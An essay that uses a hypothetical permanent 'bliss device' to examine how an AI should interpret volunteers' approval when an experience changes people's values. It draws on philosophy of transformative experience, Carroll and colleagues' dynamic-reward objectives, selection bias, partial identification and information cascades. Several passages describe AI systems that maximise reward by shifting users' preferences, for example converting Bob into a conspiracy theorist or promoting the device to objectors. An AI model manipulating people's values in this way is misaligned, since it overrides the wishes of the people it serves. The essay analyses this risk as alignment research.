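In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines a one-time offer to become a vampire. The change is painless and permanent, and modern vampires drink only the blood of cows and chickens. All your friends have already accepted. They used to have interests and views like yours, and they now say they would never go back, though they can't explain to a human what it is like. Paul calls an experience like this transformative, meaning that it teaches people something they could learn in no other way and changes what they care about most (Paul 2019, *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*).

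Paul accepts that people can learn from their friends' testimony, but thinks relying on it alone is suspect, because the friends now have vampires' preferences. In one version of the story, a vampire bites a vegetarian neighbour against her will, and she too is delighted with the result. Her delight doesn't show that the bite was good for her by the standards she had when she was bitten.

Paul advises choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. Bykvist (2015), in a review of *Transformative Experience*, finds this surprising because discovery is supposed to be valuable whether the new life is good or bad, and one would expect that people could rationally refuse to become vampires for more ordinary reasons. In any case, curiosity could justify a volunteer in trying the bliss device, but it gives an AI no reason to promote the device to people who aren't curious.

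Others think Paul underrates testimony. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. They imagine Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and hears of a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet. Entry is free, and all of the thousands of customers who have been inside greatly valued the experience. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too. She could also judge its value from other people's behaviour or from similar experiences. Cath, in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, similarly argues that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees.

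This seems right about the closet, and it means an AI should give the volunteers' reports real weight as evidence that the bliss feels wonderful. But Mary presumably leaves the closet with the same values she had when she entered. Dougherty and colleagues accept that a change of preferences raises a separate problem, because standard decision theory covers how people should act on their current preferences but not how much their future ones should count. The volunteers can't settle that problem by reporting that their new preferences are satisfied.

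### Being glad afterwards

An AI could ask whether people are glad afterwards that they changed. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) examines a similar test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Under their test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it steered would judge afterwards, if fully informed and thinking clearly, that it left them better off.

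Pettigrew's counterexample is a man who prefers to remain childless. The government nudges him into adopting, and he bonds with the child and is then glad he was nudged. The nudge passes the test, even though the government steered him towards an end he didn't have, knowing he would acquire it by adopting. An AI would be doing the same if it promoted the bliss device to people who objected and then cited their later gratitude.

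Gladness can also be poor evidence that a choice was right. In another of Pettigrew's cases, which follows an example of Elizabeth Harman's, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but there is no risk if she waits three months. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have a different one. So she can predict that she would be glad if she conceived now, but that is a bad reason to do it.

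Requiring approval both before and after would stop an AI from promoting the device to objectors, but Pettigrew argues that it fails as a general rule. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) illustrates one difficulty with the case of Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would look back and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had. She would approve of neither choice afterwards, so an AI that required such approval could recommend neither.

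In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew proposes treating the decision-maker as a group of past, present and future selves with different values, and taking a weighted average of those values. If the volunteer's earlier self rates the device at −10 and her later self rates it at +10, the device gets a positive score when the later self has more than half the weight.

The verdict then depends on the weights. Suppose an AI averaged a person's verdicts on the device over every year of her life, weighting each year equally, with −10 for each year before she starts using it and +10 for each year on it. If she will live to 80, the average is +5 if she starts at 20 and −5 if she starts at 60. The AI would therefore promote the device to the young and withhold it from the old, even if both objected equally strongly. It would also have to assume that +10 means the same to a bliss user as it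 did to her former self. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether anyone can compare the values of different selves.

### Judges who know both

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill proposed that the more valuable of two pleasures should be decided by people who have experienced both and are equally capable of enjoying both. If nearly all of them prefer one, it is the better pleasure. Mill thought these judges would choose the pleasures of thought, feeling and imagination over those of the body, and that a satisfied fool who disagreed would know only one of the two kinds.

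The volunteers may not qualify as judges even though they have lived both with and without the bliss. Mill considered people who enjoy higher pleasures when young and later sink into lower ones, and denied that they freely prefer the lower. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant, easily killed", and thought people may turn to lower pleasures because those are the only ones they can still enjoy. Similarly, a bliss user who no longer gets anything from music or friendship remembers both states but can no longer appreciate the pleasures of the earlier one.

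Mill's test could become unfalsifiable, because anyone who preferred bliss could be dismissed as having lost the capacity for anything higher. To avoid this, an AI would have to check that capacity separately, for instance by seeing whether former users still enjoy an evening with friends as much as they did before. If they do, and they still prefer the bliss, their verdict is about as good as any available. If the device is permanent, there are no former users, so Mill's test can't be run.

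In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described the best-known thought experiment about induced happiness, an experience machine that would give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank and believed it was all real. Every two years they would come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose their next two years of experiences. Even with these breaks, Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they had.

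Exits like these would make the bliss device much easier to judge, but only if they restored the user's old concerns. Ten minutes is probably too short for that. A user who had just lost her bliss might find ordinary life unbearable by contrast, or want to go back without having liked it, as may have happened with the patients who kept pressing their buttons. If she waited until these effects had passed, resumed her old life and then chose to return, her choice would be far better evidence than her contentment on the device.

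### Are outsiders any more reliable?

Using the device may make people unreliable judges of it, but people who haven't used it may be biased too. Most people refuse the experience machine. When Dan Weijers put a version of Nozick's scenario to students, 84% said they would not connect (*Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, 2014). But people tend to prefer whatever they already have, which could explain some of the refusals.

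In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested that explanation by reversing the choice. The students had to imagine a visitor telling them that, by mistake, they had been living in an experience machine. They could stay and forget the conversation, or leave for their real lives. When the visitor told them nothing about those lives, 46% chose to stay. When he said that in real life they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% did. When he said that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% still chose to stay.

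If people cared most about contact with reality, many more of these students should have left. Attachment to a familiar life seems to be a better explanation, though people might also stay out of loyalty to friends and family who they can't quite believe are unreal. Weijers tried to remove the attachment with a new scenario, in which students chose for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither was the status quo. Slightly more than half chose the machine. Weijers concluded that a fairer version of the thought experiment gives no strong evidence either for or against the view that only experiences matter.

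These surveys should make an AI less confident in people's refusals, but they don't show that people would accept permanent bliss. The machine offers what seems like a full life, with apparent friends and achievements, while the bliss device offers only the feeling. Status quo bias also affects people already on the device. It has become their status quo, so their unwillingness to leave may be no more reliable than other people's unwillingness to enter.

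### If only the feeling matters

A hedonist about well-being would say that it is a mistake to focus on verdicts. On this view, a life is good for someone to the extent that it feels good to live, whatever she or anyone else thinks of it. The teacher's earlier objections and later enthusiasm are both just opinions. If the bliss is as pleasant as it seems, it is good for her, and her change of values does not make it less good.

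Hedonists can also explain why the machine puts people off. Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) argues that people come to want contact with reality because it usually makes them happy. That desire can then persist even when reality would make them less happy, so it is weak evidence that reality is valuable for its own sake.

An AI that accepted hedonism would use the volunteers' reports as evidence of how they feel. It would still need to rule out that they want the state without liking it, but after that it would have every reason to promote the device. Suppose instead that the AI is unsure about hedonism and gives it a probability of 40%, but already knows that the device produces lasting bliss. If the device is worth +10 when hedonism is true and −10 when it is false, its expected value is −2. Hedonists and their opponents both expect users to report that they feel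 wonderful, so the reports don't favour either theory, and the expected value stays at −2 however many volunteers try the device.

This residual doubt is particularly durable because it concerns what makes a life good, which trials of the device don't test. But it lasts only if the AI keeps its standard of value separate from its users' approval. Many systems learn that standard from what people approve of, and such an AI might take a million contented users as evidence for hedonism.

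### A person whose reward function changes

Carroll and colleagues model the choice between earlier and later judgements mathematically. An ordinary decision process uses a single reward function to score every step. In a dynamic-reward process, each cognitive state θ, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, has its own reward function. Her state can change from step to step, and the AI's actions can change it. The same action can therefore get different scores depending on the state from which she judges it.

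Whoever designs the AI has to decide which version that is. Two natural choices are to let her judge each step as she is at the time, or to let her judge every step as she was at the start:

$$\text{real-time total} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, a_t \mid \theta_t) \qquad \text{initial total} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, a_t \mid \theta_1)$$

Here *H* is the number of steps, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the AI's action at step *t*, and *R* is the score the person gives that situation and action when she is in the cognitive state written after the bar.

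The case of Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, shows the difference. He scores the first step of his conversion at −100 and each later step at +100, but scores every step at zero if the AI leaves him alone. Over ten steps, an AI that maximises real-time reward totals −100 + 9 × 100 = +800 for converting him, so it does. An AI that uses his initial preferences scores all ten steps at −100, a total of −1,000, so it leaves him alone.

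That argument for using initial preferences no longer holds if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist. The same AI then gives him conspiracy theories at every step, and if he recovers, it converts him back against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining the AI on Bob's latest preferences may not help, because by then he may say he wants to stay as he is. With the bliss device, an AI that learned people's preferences before the trial would protect everyone who objected, but one that first learned them after half the population had enrolled would keep that half enrolled.

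Following people's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that the AI will leave their values alone. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though his later self would score that life at −10 per step. Someone who had always longed for permanent bliss could likewise be kept in it even if the device took away her enthusiasm for it.

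Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. To apply them to bliss, suppose an AI has learned from the volunteers that the device reliably changes people's rating of each year on it from −10 to +10. It must now decide what to do about a woman who objects:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Promotes the device if she will use it for more than two years |
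| Final reward | Hers at the end | Promotes it, and ignores her objection |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Leaves her alone, but keeps anyone on the device who was already on it |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have developed without the AI | Leaves her alone, unless she would have come to approve anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, if the AI doesn't affect how it develops | Does not promote it, since that would change her judgement |
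| Myopic reward | Hers now, with no thought for later steps | Leaves her alone, unless entry is attractive from the first moment |
| Privileged reward | One standard that the designers consider correct | Depends entirely on the standard |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement she could come to have | Leaves her alone, because her present self would rather it did |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. It allows only policies that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as inaction, and among those it picks one that can't be made better for one version without making it worse for another. This is the safest of the eight objectives, but in many settings it permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective risks either causing unwanted influence or being impractically cautious.

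Long horizons make real-time reward especially risky. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preferences, that if the average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Permanent bliss fits this description almost perfectly. The initial objection subtracts a fixed amount from the total reward, and each extra year on the device helps to offset it.

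The numbers also can't show whether a change is good. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the AI's influence seem desirable. If the story were about therapy instead of conspiracy theories, the −100 could be a frightened patient's rating of her first session, and the +100 her rating of each session once she has begun to recover. An AI that saw only the ratings would have to treat Bob and the patient alike.

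### Which changes are legitimate?

It would help to know which changes of values people can accept as their own. Sometimes a person wants the change in advance. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness above everything but would like to value it a little less, and could do so by spending time with a more light-hearted friend. If a volunteer hoped in the same way to care more about pleasure, her later approval would fulfil a wish she had before the trial, whereas the approval of someone who had dreaded becoming that sort of person would not.

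Ratings and choices alone rarely show why somebody changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over several sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair about 6–20% of the time. Some gradually relied on fewer facts about the patients. An AI should ignore that change if they were tired, but follow it if they had worked out what mattered to them. The choices fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Bliss volunteers could give reasons too, but the device may have shaped those as well as their ratings and choices.

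How long a change lasts doesn't settle which verdict to use either. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations made people's moral judgements either stricter or more lenient, and that the effects were stronger two weeks later. A volunteer who gives the same answer every month has a stable preference, but she may have formed it in a way she would not have accepted.

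Regret is a more promising sign. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can disempower their users, gives criteria for telling distorted values from legitimately developed ones. Signs of distortion include a user later complaining that the AI talked her into a moral position, or resenting that she deferred to it. These criteria should catch many ordinary cases of manipulation, but they would miss a device that removed the capacity for regret, because its users would never complain.

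In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) say an AI's plan meets the condition of "reflective endorsement" if the person, looking back with the preferences she has at the end, would not much prefer to have done something else. As a test of legitimacy, this has the same weakness as asking the adoptive father whether he is glad, since permanent bliss would pass easily.

But Kanwal and Tran also require bounded influence, which limits how far an AI may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under a baseline policy. It caps both the gap at any one step and the total over time. If the device moves a person's rating by 20 points and keeps it there, the total grows by 20 every year and reaches 1,000 after 50 years. It will eventually exceed any fixed cap, however happy she is. Kanwal and Tran also want an AI that is unsure of someone's preferences to keep her future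 options open, which counts strongly against a permanent device.

These limits depend on numbers and baselines that somebody has to choose, as Kanwal and Tran acknowledge. If the baseline is a world in which nobody uses the device, promoting it uses up the budget quickly. If the baseline is a world in which friends would have persuaded her to try it anyway, the AI's influence is close to zero, and the limit hardly restrains it. A strict limit could also block good changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants which aim at a user's current preferences fail to allow for changes in the user or in society.

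Armstrong's work suggests treating the objector's −10 as what a person now wants for a distant situation, and the user's +10 as what a person wants once in it. The two can differ. A rich woman may say that she would save if she were poor, yet spend if she became poor, and neither is obviously her true preference. An AI that always follows the earlier view may leave people objecting to the wishes of their former selves, while one that follows the later view can influence the answer by how it brings them into the situation. Armstrong's default is to stay out of situations this ambiguous, so an AI that followed it would not promote the device merely because the volunteers were satisfied.

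An AI that did want to learn from the volunteers could at least ask them more than once. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes collecting people's judgements in the moment and again later, when they have seen the consequences. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the more power an AI has to shape preferences, the greater the need for reflective endorsement, reversibility and independent measures of well-being. For the bliss device, endorsement and measures of well-being would be much more informative if the change were reversible. A volunteer who could leave the state and recover her old concerns could say whether she endorsed the change by her old standards as well as by those she held in the state, and researchers could compare her life in and out of it without relying on her word alone.

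## What do volunteers reveal about everyone else?

Reports from a trial can all be true and still mislead an AI about the public, because each describes only the person who gives it. Even if the bliss device is reversible, the volunteers endorse it by both their old standards and their new ones, and nobody exaggerates, the AI learns only what the device did for the people who tried it. It still doesn't know what the device would do for those who stayed away, some of whom may have had good reasons for not volunteering.

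### Who volunteers first

The people who expect to benefit most from something tend to volunteer for it first. This is called selection on gains, and the standard account, the Roy model, comes from a 1951 paper by the economist A. D. Roy about people who choose between hunting rabbits and fishing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people don't choose between the two at random, so a gap between hunters' and fishermen's earnings partly reflects who chose which. A hunter who earns less than the average fisherman might earn even less if he took up fishing.

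Suppose one person in ten would gain 8 from the bliss device and the other nine would lose 2. The population average is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. What the AI sees depends on how much more likely the gainers are to volunteer:

| How many times as likely gainers are to volunteer | Gainers among volunteers | Volunteers' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −1.0 |
| 2.25 | 20% | 0 |
| 5 | 36% | +1.6 |
| 20 | 69% | +4.9 |
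| 100 | 92% | +7.2 |

A fairly weak tendency is enough to hide the harm. At twenty to one, the AI would see an average gain of 4.9 from a device that would make the average person worse off.

Volunteers can select on gains from a state that nobody has been in, because they don't have to predict those gains. Someone who cares more than most people about pleasure and less about work may be both quicker to volunteer and better off on the device. The FDA had a related worry about the MDMA trials when it asked for fewer participants who had already used the drug. But if the first volunteers had tried every drug available and found the device dull by comparison, their reports would understate its value to everyone else.

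Volunteering can still be a good way to decide who uses the device. If only the gainers used it, one person in ten would gain 8 and nobody would lose anything. But it is a mistake to treat +4.9 as a forecast for the public.

### Volunteers who go quiet

The bias grows if unhappy volunteers leave the trial or stop answering. At twenty to one, if half of the losers stop answering, the average among those who still answer rises from +4.9 to +6.2, and if nine in ten stop, it rises to +7.6. Missing answers can mislead the AI even when the volunteers are a perfect cross-section of the public. If all the gainers answer but only a tenth of the losers do, a true average of −1 appears to be +3.3.

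AI developers already work with feedback that has gaps like these. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant, users rated only about 0.6% of the assistant's replies. *Who's in Charge?* cautions that people who give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are a self-selected group, and may do so mostly when the answer was notably good or bad.

In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) tried to estimate what a consumer-goods firm's customers thought when they gave no rating. Only 537 of 8,880 support conversations ended with a rating. Hong and Potteiger had a language model read all the transcripts and estimate satisfaction on a five-point scale. The estimates averaged 3.62 for rated conversations and 2.91 for all conversations. They correlated fairly well with customers' own ratings, at about 0.65, but nobody could check them for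 customers who gave none.

Silence from an individual volunteer is also hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user may like a chatbot's answer and still not copy it, so not copying doesn't show that the user disliked it. Similarly, a volunteer on the bliss device might stop filling in questionnaires because she is miserable or because she is too contented to bother.

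### The range that the reports allow

An AI could try to work out what the reports imply without assuming anything about the people who haven't tried the device. The economist Charles Manski developed the method for this. If a share *p* of the population has tried the device and gives it an average score of *m* on a scale from 0 to 1, everyone else's average could be anything from 0 to 1, so

$$p\,m \;\le\; \text{population average} \;\le\; p\,m + (1-p)$$

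If 1% of people have tried the device and score it 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the population average can lie anywhere from 0.009 to 0.999. The width of that range, 0.99, is the share of people who haven't tried it.

One per cent of the world is about 80 million people. If the AI surveyed all of them instead of a random thousand, it would know the 0.9 more precisely, but the range would stay just as wide because both surveys describe the same 1%. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, make the same point about missing data in general. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, but getting data on the missing people or making an assumption about them does.

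If ordinary life scores 0.5, an AI that wanted a guarantee that the device is better on average would have to wait until 0.9*p* exceeded 0.5, that is, until about 56% of the population had tried it. A guarantee would be of limited use by then.

Many statisticians find such ranges too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that William Cochran considered the idea for surveys in the 1950s but dropped it because the results were so conservative. In a May 2024 election poll, for example, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. Dominitz and Manski calculate that, without assumptions, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Pollsters can narrow this range because they can compare their forecasts with election results and learn how far people who don't respond tend to differ from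 those who do. Researchers can't make a similar comparison for the bliss device, because people who have never used it have no existing score to discover.

An AI could still assume a limit on how much non-volunteers differ from volunteers. If non-volunteers would score the device no higher than volunteers and at most 0.3 lower, the population average lies between about 0.60 and 0.90, and the device beats ordinary life. If they might score it 0.5 lower, the bottom of the range falls to about 0.41, and the device might not beat ordinary life. The decision therefore depends on whether the gap could be larger than about 0.4, and the volunteers' reports contain no information about that. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust.

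Dominitz and Manski report that machine-learning researchers usually make the strongest assumption, that missing people resemble the observed ones. An AI built that way would score the device at 0.9 for everybody. They doubt that current AI will find better assumptions than people do. They may underrate what a very capable AI could infer from how brains differ, but its confidence would then come from neuroscience, not the trial.

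The AI's choice also depends on its decision rule. An AI that judges each option by its worst case would withhold the device, because promoting it could lead to a score as low as 0.009. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, instead favours choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. If the AI must put everyone on the device or no one, its maximum regret is 0.5 − 0.009 = 0.491 for promoting the device and 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 for withholding it, so it promotes the device. Before the trial the two figures were equal, so a single volunteer scoring above 0.5 would have been enough to make the AI promote it. This result depends on ordinary life scoring 0.5, and the same AI would withhold the device if ordinary life scored 0.6.

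### Ten energy trials and the next hundred

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured how far early results can mislead even when each is sound. The US company Opower worked with electricity utilities to send households letters that compared their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013 there had been 111 trials with 8.6 million households. Households were randomly assigned to get the letters or not, so each result was a fair measure for the households in that trial. Allcott used detailed records of 508,000 households in the first ten trials to forecast the average energy saving in the next 101.

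The two methods forecast average savings of about 1.67% and 1.92%, but the true average was 1.26%. In a national programme, errors of that size would have overstated the first year's savings by $560–920 million. Both methods adjusted for differences in houses and occupants, but the bias remained. The later sites had more homes with electric heating, which tended to save more, so one method's forecast rose when it should have fallen.

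Some utilities had deliberately started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. But Opower and the utilities had little idea in advance which areas would respond best, and much of the selection was unintentional. Richer and more environmentalist areas adopted the programme sooner, and their residents also responded more to the letters. The first volunteers for the bliss device could likewise respond more strongly than other people would, even if nobody planned it.

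The letters saved energy at all 111 sites, so the bias exaggerated a benefit without hiding any harm. Allcott also describes a surgical case in which the bias may have hidden harm. Two large trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck used only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The results were good, and use of the operation nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better on drugs.

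### Five sentences about hospital patients

In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotics. Becker notes in the *BMJ* that their records covered 39,946 inpatients, about a third of whom had received the drugs. Doctors later cited the letter to support prescribing opioids for chronic pain, which often meant months of treatment at home.

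In 2017 David Juurlink and colleagues counted 608 citations of the letter. According to Inverse, 439 of them used it as evidence that opioids were safe, and citations rose sharply after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. The Washington Times (2017) reports that 491 did not mention that the patients were in hospital. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* adds that their stays were brief, and that Jick regrets how others used the letter. CBS News quotes one citation that described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

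These patients were not volunteers, but people made the same mistake of applying a finding about one group in one setting to everybody. Some cases may also have been missed. Juurlink told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out further problems, including addictions discovered after patients had gone home.

An AI that learned about opioids from this literature would have seen the claim hundreds of times, usually without the qualification. If it treated each citation as separate evidence, it would have become very confident in a claim based on only five sentences. Reports about the first bliss trials could just as easily omit that the subjects were volunteers.

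### Inviting people at random

The obvious remedy is to stop relying on volunteers. Allcott shows that even a fairly small number of randomly chosen sites would have produced much better forecasts than the sites that actually went first. But households received the letters automatically and had to call to cancel, which only about 0.6% did in the first year. Testing the bliss device this way would mean putting people on it without asking them.

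If people have to agree to take part, inviting them at random leaves most of the original problem in place. Suppose the AI invites 10,000 people at random, and 40% of gainers accept but only 2% of losers. That gives 400 gainers and 180 losers, and the average is again +4.9. A planned study of US job-training centres had a similar problem. Its designers hoped to choose the centres at random, but only 16 of the 200 they approached agreed to take part.

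Random invitation does show the AI that 94% of people refused. It also lets the AI compare everyone it invited, including those who refused, with people it didn't invite. In this example the invited group gains an average of about 0.28 per person, which is a fair estimate of what another round of similar invitations would do. That estimate doesn't show what would happen to the people who refused. *Efficient semiparametric estimation of marginal treatment effects with genetic instrumental variables* (2026) warns that the people whose choices such a design changes may be a small and unrepresentative group, and Dominitz and Manski argue that an average for that group alone is not what a decision-maker needs.

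### Paying reluctant people

The AI could learn more by also offering some of the people it invites a large payment. Suppose this raises acceptance to 60% of gainers and 20% of losers. Leaving out the value of the money itself, the results per 10,000 invitations would be:

| | Without payment | With payment | Extra people who accept because of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gainers | 400 | 600 | 200 |
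| Losers | 180 | 1,800 | 1,620 |
| Average effect | +4.9 | +0.5 | −0.9 |

The last column is the most useful. The overall average is still positive, so an AI that looked only at that figure would keep promoting the device. Comparing the two groups would show that the reluctant people did badly, so the rest of the public probably would too. With several levels of payment, the AI could also trace how the effect changes as people become more reluctant.

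This is probably the best remedy for a state that people can leave with their values unchanged. It works much less well for a state that changes their values, because the 1,620 people made worse off might then sincerely report a gain. The warning in the last column would disappear, and the AI would conclude that even reluctant people benefit.

If the state is permanent, the experiment also does the harm it was meant to detect, and those 1,620 people would be worse off for life. Payment makes this harder to defend, since it attracts people who need money. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a founding document of research ethics, requires voluntary consent and states that participants should be free to end an experiment they can no longer continue, which they could not do if the state were permanent.

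### Following up and filling in

Tracking down volunteers who leave is cheaper and raises fewer objections. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers score the device at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other 20 have stopped responding. The average for the whole group is then between 0.72 and 0.92. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) narrows such ranges by limiting how many people are missing for reasons related to their outcome. If at most five of the 20 are missing for such reasons, and the other 15 resemble those who answered, the range shrinks to about 0.86–0.91. Finding the 20 and getting their scores would be better still.

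When people can switch a device off, those who quit may be the most informative participants, because they can describe the state from outside it. Nobody can quit a permanent device, so a complete set of answers would no longer be reassuring. Even the most thorough follow-up covers only people who volunteered.

The AI could instead model who volunteers and correct for it. The simplest correction gives more weight to people from under-represented groups. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) found that this improved models trained on the judgements of unrepresentative annotators. But weighting works only for differences that somebody has recorded. The important difference between volunteers and other people may be how much they mind losing touch with their old lives, which censuses don't record.

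Weighting also needs at least a few people of every kind. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows how this can fail when users both write the questions and rate the answers. Medical experts tend to ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and like them, so a reward model may learn to favour jargon without any data on how other people would rate the same answers. If no parents of young children volunteer for the bliss device, weighting the other volunteers cannot make up for their absence.

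Economists have modelled the decision to take part along with its result. In the 1970s, for example, they tried to estimate what people without jobs would earn by assuming that people work only if the wage is above some personal minimum. Dominitz and Manski note that other economists came to doubt the strong assumptions these models needed. An AI could make the models more credible by varying its payments at random, but it would still have to guess about anyone more reluctant than the most reluctant person it had recruited.

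Collecting ordinary preferences from a wider public is much easier. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Gaps remain, and even the comparatively broad sample in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes people from only one African country. But these participants only had to answer questions or compare a chatbot's replies, whereas someone who would hate permanent bliss would have to enter it to supply the missing data.

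### People who would refuse at any price

Suppose 30% of people would refuse the device whatever the payment. Without assumptions about them, the range for the population average is at least 0.3 wide. If the other 70% all tried the device and gave it an average of 0.6, the population average could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.72, so the AI still wouldn't know whether the device was better than ordinary life for people as a whole. Only forced trials could remove that doubt.

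An AI that gave the device only to people who accepted it would not need to know how it would affect those who refused. But if the AI advertises the device more heavily, or if people start to copy friends who already use it, some people who would once have refused will accept. The first volunteers' reports are a poor guide to how the device will affect them.

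## Does wide uptake show that people want the state?

Suppose the AI stops asking people what they think of the bliss device and counts how many join. This relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that someone who could have had either of two things presumably preferred the one she picked. Choices have some advantages over reports. People usually have to give something up to make them, and a person who joins after looking into the device probably knows things about her own life that the AI doesn't. An AI that learns from behaviour will therefore tend to treat each new user as more evidence in the device's favour.

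The last premise of the trial loop relies on wide uptake showing that people want the state. The first users may be unusual because those who expect to gain most tend to go first, and a million later users seem much harder to dismiss. But counting the later users as a million votes assumes that each decided independently and that refusing would have left them no worse off than before the device existed. Wide uptake tends to undermine both assumptions.

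### How two choices can decide for everyone

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that rational people can follow one another into a mistake. In a version of their model for the bliss device, the device is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time. People decide one after another whether to join, and they can see earlier people's choices but not their hunches.

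Ann goes first and follows her hunch. If she joins, Ben can tell that her hunch was favourable. He joins too if his own hunch is favourable, and if it isn't, the two hunches cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both of them join, and Carla's hunch is unfavourable. Ann's hunch was favourable and Ben's probably was, so the evidence still favours the device and Carla joins anyway. Dev, who comes next, knows that Carla would have joined whatever her hunch was. He therefore learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people do best to ignore their own information and copy the people before them.

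If the device is good, Ann joins with probability 0.7. Ben then joins with probability 0.85, which is 0.7 plus half of the remaining 0.3, so both join with probability 0.595. The other cases work the same way:

| First two choices | If the device is good | If the device is bad | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both join | 0.595 | 0.195 | Everyone joins |
| One joins, one refuses | 0.21 | 0.21 | The next person starts afresh |
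| Both refuse | 0.195 | 0.595 | Everyone refuses |

A cascade almost always begins sooner or later, and the chance that none has begun after ten people is about 1 in 2,500. If *p* is the accuracy of each hunch, the probability that the eventual cascade is correct is

$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

At *p* = 0.7 this is about 0.75, so about a quarter of cascades are wrong.

Suppose the AI sees the first ten people join. If it treats each choice as reflecting an independent hunch, each one multiplies the odds that the device is good by 7/3, and the AI becomes 99.98% confident. It should be only 75% confident, because only the first two choices carried any information. Even after ten million people had joined, the right figure would still be 75%, hardly better than one person's hunch. If people had published their hunches, the AI could have become almost certain of the truth.

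The order in which people choose can also matter more than what they know. If the first two people have favourable hunches and the next two have unfavourable ones, everybody joins, but if the unfavourable pair chooses first, everybody refuses. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes similar effects outside the model. In experiments, researchers ran several separate music markets where people could see which songs others had downloaded, and a song's popularity in one market was a poor guide to its popularity in another. The survey also cites evidence that patients turn down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

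Users of the bliss device also tell others how it went, which helps later users choose but doesn't guarantee that they choose correctly. In an example from the survey, one option is worth either 1 or −1 and another either 2 or −2, and everyone can see what earlier people received. If early evidence favours the first option and it turns out to be worth 1, people may keep choosing it and never discover that the other was worth 2. More precise reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely, because people start to rely on them sooner. The bliss device may also have changed the reviewers' judgement.

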